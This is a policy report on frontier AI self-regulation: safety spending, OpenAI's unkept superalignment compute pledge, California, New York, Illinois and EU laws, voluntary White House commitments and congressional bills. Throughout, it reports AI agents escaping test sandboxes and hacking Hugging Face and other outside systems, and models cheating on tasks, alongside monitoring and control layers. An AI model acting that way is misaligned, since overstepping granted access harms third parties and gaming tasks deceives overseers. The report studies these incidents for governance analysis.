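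The count also misses unpublished work. A team might spend a year building filters against biological weapons and never write a paper, perhaps because a detailed one would help attackers. A paper on a short experiment also counts as much as one on a major discovery.

Data on safety staffing are incomplete. Z.ai told the institute that it had at least ten technical staff in a safety centre that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, including interpretability and alignment evaluations, but the list does not show how large they are. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, inside and outside companies. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research, because a small team with a lot of computing power could then achieve more than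 a large team without it.

Companies do disclose some of their external grants. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI created. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also give researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to about $1,000 per researcher. These are small amounts for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a single leading model. The non-profit that controls OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment, but this covers curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI.

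Grants to outsiders may be a tiny part of what a company spends on safety, so they are weak evidence of neglect. How a company divides computing power among its research teams would be better evidence, because the teams compete for it, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20 per cent?

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power. It said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike led the new team set up for this work.

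OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply is only a fortieth of its 2026 supply.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

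As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did not keep the promise, although it moved the work to other teams and still publishes safety research. The announcement set no yearly amount and did not commit OpenAI to reporting what it had spent. Yearly targets and spending reports would have made a shortfall easier to spot.

By coincidence, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident also uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This may do more for safety today than the 2023 research would have. However, monitoring catches bad behaviour that people or other models can recognise, whereas the superalignment team was looking for ways to control models whose work people could no longer judge.

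In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for an even larger share, a third of AI research budgets. They described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, which appeals to a sense of balance. There is no agreed way to calculate the right share, and a fixed one would ignore how much the research can achieve. In the invented example, the careful developer should spend $300 million if halving the risk costs $100 million, and nothing if it costs $1 billion.

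A company could also change its safety share by relabelling its work. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful. One company might count all of this training as safety work and another might count none of it, even if both did the same work.

### Which problems are hard, and which are neglected?

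The results are better evidence of neglect than the spending figures. Anthropic cut its sandbox rate by more than 90 per cent in five months, and leading developers have reduced cheating on ordinary tasks to a few per cent. A company that can build a frontier model could probably do much better than 50 or 60 per cent. Cheaper models may be harder to train well, and a developer might lower its score by training on similar tests without fixing the underlying behaviour. Still, neglect seems the more likely explanation for the results of the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's list.

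Robustness seems neglected up to a point, and hard to improve beyond it. The gap between 0.3 and 11.4 per cent suggests that the worst developers could improve a lot with known methods. But even the best safeguards sometimes fail, and nobody has shown how to get the failure rate close enough to zero for the most dangerous kinds of help.

Interpretability looks like a hard problem. Several well-funded companies have worked on it for years, and none can certify a frontier model. But a hard problem can also be neglected. Bengio and colleagues thought some safety problems might need "leaps of progress", and that few people had worked on many of them. If a solution will take ten years of research, starting late is a serious mistake even if doubling the spending would not halve the time.

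Some failures had nothing to do with missing science, such as OpenAI's failure to use its monitoring software before the Hugging Face incident and the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Ziosi and colleagues blame problems like these on poor implementation, and a larger research budget might not have prevented either one.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that capabilities have advanced faster than several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. This can happen even while those practices improve. If a company's safeguards become twice as good while its models become four times as dangerous, the overall risk still rises.

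### Do commercial models drive safety progress?

Developers can reply that selling powerful models makes most of this progress possible. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study those problems. The systems are expensive to build, and customers help pay for them.

Customers also want some of the same things as safety researchers. Businesses do not want an agent that deletes a colleague's files without telling anyone, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating. The two companies with the lowest cheating rates are among the most successful at selling AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also produced 114 of the 127 safety papers (90 per cent) on the Future of Life Institute's list. Companies that publish little safety research may still contribute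 by releasing their models' weights. The institute notes that this gives outside researchers deep access to models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

This is a good argument against the idea that profit and safety always conflict, but a weaker one for the idea that profit will produce enough safety. Google and SpaceXAI also sell their models, and each has one that cheats in more than half of its runs. Successful companies may publish more safety research because they can afford more research of every kind.

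Commercial pressure also works best on faults that customers notice. They could not have noticed the weak safeguards on the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered it to them.

The same revenue also pays for more capable models. Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did, but Kovacs reports that it is better at finding security flaws in software. Each remaining escape could therefore do more damage.

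## Do the new laws and agreements close the gap?

A law can require precautions that customers would never notice or pay for. By late 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI and the European Union had begun enforcing one, while the US federal government still relied mostly on voluntary agreements. How much these laws and agreements add to self-regulation depends on who decides what counts as safe, who checks, what the penalties are for a breach, and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

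### Three state laws and a European one

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Large frontier developers | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations |
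| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and serious incidents | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar, plus outside audits | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect weights, report serious incidents |
| **Whose safety standard** | The company's own | The company's own | The company's own | The law's general duties, with details in a code of practice |
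| **Who checks** | The attorney general, after the event | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Outside auditors | The European Commission |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil fines | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| **Can anyone stop a release?** | No | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

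An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, so the thresholds measure how much computing went into training a model.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

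New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the only provision that would have limited the danger itself, regardless of what a company had promised, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on dropped it and stayed close to California's law.

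Illinois appears to go further than the other two in checking compliance, because its law brings in outside auditors. They could catch a company that ignores its framework, but if the framework requires very little, the company will pass the audit anyway.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that companies did not write. A code of practice spells out those duties for developers that sign it, and names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The EU therefore sets an outside standard for how these companies assess risk, but lets them choose how much risk to accept, as long as they justify the choice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still comply with the act and show in some other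 way that it does.

Europe's fines are also far larger. Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would bring in enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes. Europe could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million.

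### A thinner document for the law

Companies have a reason to promise less if they can be fined for breaking their promises. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

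Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that accuses AI companies of breaking their commitments, so this is a critic's account. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a company won't experiment with ambitious promises if every failed experiment might lead to a penalty. Keeping the ambitious policy outside the law leaves room for such experiments. But then the law enforces only the modest policy, and the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the ambitious one, which nobody could enforce.

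Dean Ball, who proposed the licensed private regulators discussed earlier, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the system in American accounting, where an independent non-profit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the non-profit.

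### The first test of California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but could not rule it out, and was "activating the associated safeguards".

OpenAI's framework requires protections against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, before the company uses a High model widely internally. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not put these protections in place and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

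OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the system card. The card came out with the model, so anyone relying on the framework learned of OpenAI's interpretation only at release.

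Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough. OpenAI said it was not, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

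Several outsiders thought the text was clear, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. Their reading seems more natural, because the autonomy condition appears only in the framework's description of the risk, not in its list of safeguards.

California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the state was investigating. No ruling or penalty has become public since.

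### What ambiguity does to enforcement

To win a case like this, the state would have to show that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model was autonomous enough, using tests that OpenAI itself calls indirect. If the state had an even chance of winning on the wording, of proving autonomy if it lost on the wording, and of proving that the safeguards were missing, it would win three times in eight. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be $375,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying an important product.

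A company can also resolve the ambiguity in its own favour, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have added the autonomy condition to its list before releasing the model, which would have made the same release easier to defend. The change would have made the framework more honest without giving the public any extra protection. The Midas Project's founder made a similar point when he called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

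Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could apply that rule to safety frameworks, so that a company would lose any dispute over an unclear sentence in its own framework. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, but also a stronger reason to write less, unless the law specified what a framework must contain.

Clear wording makes it easier to see when a company has exceeded a limit, but the company can still argue about where the limit applies. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

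Google's case was less clear. The company had promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its existing evaluations covered the update, then said it had carried out additional ones.

### The White House's voluntary agreements

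The federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. An executive order in June 2026 set up a process through which developers may give officials limited access to a model shortly before releasing it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objects that review lets officials learn about risks but isn't enough for accountability, which also requires standards and a way to judge a company against them. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee the government too.

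On 29 September, after a summer in which three leading developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, President Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Four were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk also signed. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, under which each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

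1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

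The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

These are sensible things to ask for. Most companies scored badly on internal audit and independent oversight in SaferAI's 2025 assessment, and the second, third and fourth layers address those weaknesses. The first layer covers models in training, so it applies to a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, the commitment would have been useful, because a board committee that heard directly from the worried staff might have overruled the executives.

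However, the auditors only have to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter designed to stop half of all attackers would pass if it stopped half. The text sets no limit on risk and no deadline, and it does not require companies to publish audits or withhold models that fail them. It also does not define what makes a board committee independent. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

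Nobody outside the companies is responsible for enforcing the safety accord that six AI companies signed with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced enforcement mechanism. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

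Brookings has published the most sustained criticism, by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, from earlier in September, discussed how to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. After the signing, he complained that the pact left companies to define their own oversight. Brookings had already called in 2024 for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that applied to everyone. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

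The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The two assessments disagree more about what should follow the commitment than about what it does.

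### An industry standards body

The companies may also create an organisation to test one another's models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

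Hassabis's model for an AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Its power comes from the law. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine members or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI body with a staff like FINRA's but without its legal backing would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which companies could ignore without penalty.

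*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes giving it that backing by letting the industry write binding safety rules under government oversight. This could solve the problem in the earlier payoff table, because a company that took more care would know that its rivals had to do the same. It would also let competitors control one another's access to the market. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

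The Constitution is also an obstacle, because American courts allow private bodies to help regulate an industry only if a government agency stays in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could block a release might need the same kind of review, which would require an agency that understood frontier models. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) advises caution and recommends limiting new governance efforts to clear market failures and cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development.

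Testing alone may not change much. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside evaluators also need measurement standards, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and rules that make companies fix what evaluators find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

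### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials can also use older laws against AI companies. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not announced any finding.

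The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it may be able to give some voluntary promises legal force. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, and no auditor does, the statement could be deceptive even though no law required an audit. This works best for specific promises, because deception would be hard to prove if a company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

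The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack but was already on sale. If the exemption does cover the prototype, the Act would leave a large gap in the regulation of internal models' most dangerous work.

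The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have also filed a class action against OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face incident. They allege that the break-in violated the state's computer fraud law, and argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. A separate 2025 California law bars that defence, but the fraud law mostly concerns people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that it knew what its agents were doing. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

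Liability could make a developer pay for the harm instead of for breaking its framework, which none of the state laws does. In the earlier payoff table, a firm chose to be careful once it paid more than 35 per cent of the expected loss. But the outcome of this case is hard to predict, and uncertainty weakens the incentive. Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

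### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Any of them would provide the power to stop a release, which the state laws lack.

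| Proposal | Gap it would mainly fill | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Checking, by requiring developers to embed outside evaluators | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Control over release, by requiring approval for advanced models | Approval comes too late for harm during development |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Harm before release and harm to outsiders, through government evaluators inside companies and liability to third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

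A rule requiring approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warnings in May and June, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give victims a clearer claim. The MONITOR Act looks more useful for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because a regulator could have settled what safeguards the model needed before anyone used it. None of the proposals would recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

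The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three proposals that directly addresses the worry behind the developers' September calls for a slowdown. But Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its much-improved successor five months apart, so 18 months could easily cover several generations of models.

Each proposal has an uncertain future. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". In March the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. This plan would have left frontier developers with fewer legal duties than they have now.

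### Objections to binding rules

Trump defended the Joint Commitment partly by saying that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Governments' lack of expertise is a serious objection to giving a new agency complicated licensing duties overnight, but a weaker one to making companies keep records, report incidents and admit evaluators, which is also how an agency would learn. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a team capable of finding faults in frontier models.

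**Rules go out of date.** Johnson said that the House's own AI task force report was already obsolete, less than two years after its publication. Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold, and a year later it would fall below Europe's too. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the numbers, and SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on its definitions. They can also require results, such as preventing AI agents from entering other people's computers, which will still make sense when the models change.

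**Fixed compliance costs favor large companies.** A requirement that costs $10 million a year takes 0.05 per cent of a $20 billion company's revenue but 5 per cent of a $200 million company's. California exempts smaller developers from the main duties in its law for this reason. The exemption protects competition, but it would also cover a small company with a very dangerous model. A better test might combine company size with model abilities, which would have to be measured.

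**Different rules in different places are costly.** Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of rules is expensive and confusing, and that one federal law should replace the states' laws. For frontier AI, the patchwork is still fairly small because the state laws have similar aims and methods. In September, their lead sponsors issued a joint appeal, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which treated the recent hacking by AI agents as a warning. A single federal law would be simpler, but a weak one would reduce the burden mainly by reducing protection.

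The EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a model in Europe, so a company cannot escape them by moving its headquarters, and foreign rivals that offer models there must follow them too. A company can still withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024. It could also move its research elsewhere and sell only the results in Europe, so relocation is a bigger problem for rules on internal models.

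Koonin makes a broader version of this objection in a paper on AI regulation. Researchers publish their methods, anyone with money can buy computing power, and no country can decide alone what AI will be able to do. Koonin thinks rules on how people use AI are much more feasible than rules on developing it, because verification is difficult, the parties are self-interested, and the technology has beneficial uses. He concludes that some approaches to governance would backfire, but not that governance is impossible.

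He is right that unilateral rules have limits, since California cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model. But verification is easier in some cases than in others. A frontier training run needs an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide and which few companies can afford. An inspector inside one of those companies could learn a lot about its development without policing every programmer. A rule that binds only American companies cannot remove the danger from others, but it can still prevent an American company's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

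In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) seek a middle course between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They want rules that are international in scope, and they want civil society and the people AI affects to have a voice. They also argue that swift legislation would help American technology by restoring public trust, whereas the usual complaint is that safety rules hold an industry back.

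### Preparing society for failures

Even good rules for developers will miss some models, so society also needs defences that work when a safeguard fails. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe this resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, so they put much of their effort into arguing for institutional reform.

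For a cyberattack, resilience could mean that hospitals keep offline backups and software companies fix flaws quickly. For a biological attack, it could mean that firms that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering, and that health services detect outbreaks early. These measures help whether the attacker used a leading company's model, a stolen copy or no AI at all.

In the earlier example of biological misuse, safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of would-be attackers left an expected 0.005 attacks a year. If the same people used an open-weight copy without safeguards, the figure would be 0.5. If better screening of DNA orders halved an attacker's chance of success, it would prevent 0.0025 attacks a year where the safeguards were in place and 0.25, a hundred times as many, where the developer had lost control of the model.

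But resilience does not replace rules for developers. Hospitals and water companies would pay to protect themselves from risks that someone else created, which is the externality problem again. Many of them are short of money, and they improve their defences much more slowly than developers improve their models. Resilience also helps less against a failure that spreads before anyone can respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is therefore most useful as a guide to where extra public money should go, especially for threats from models that no regulator can recall.
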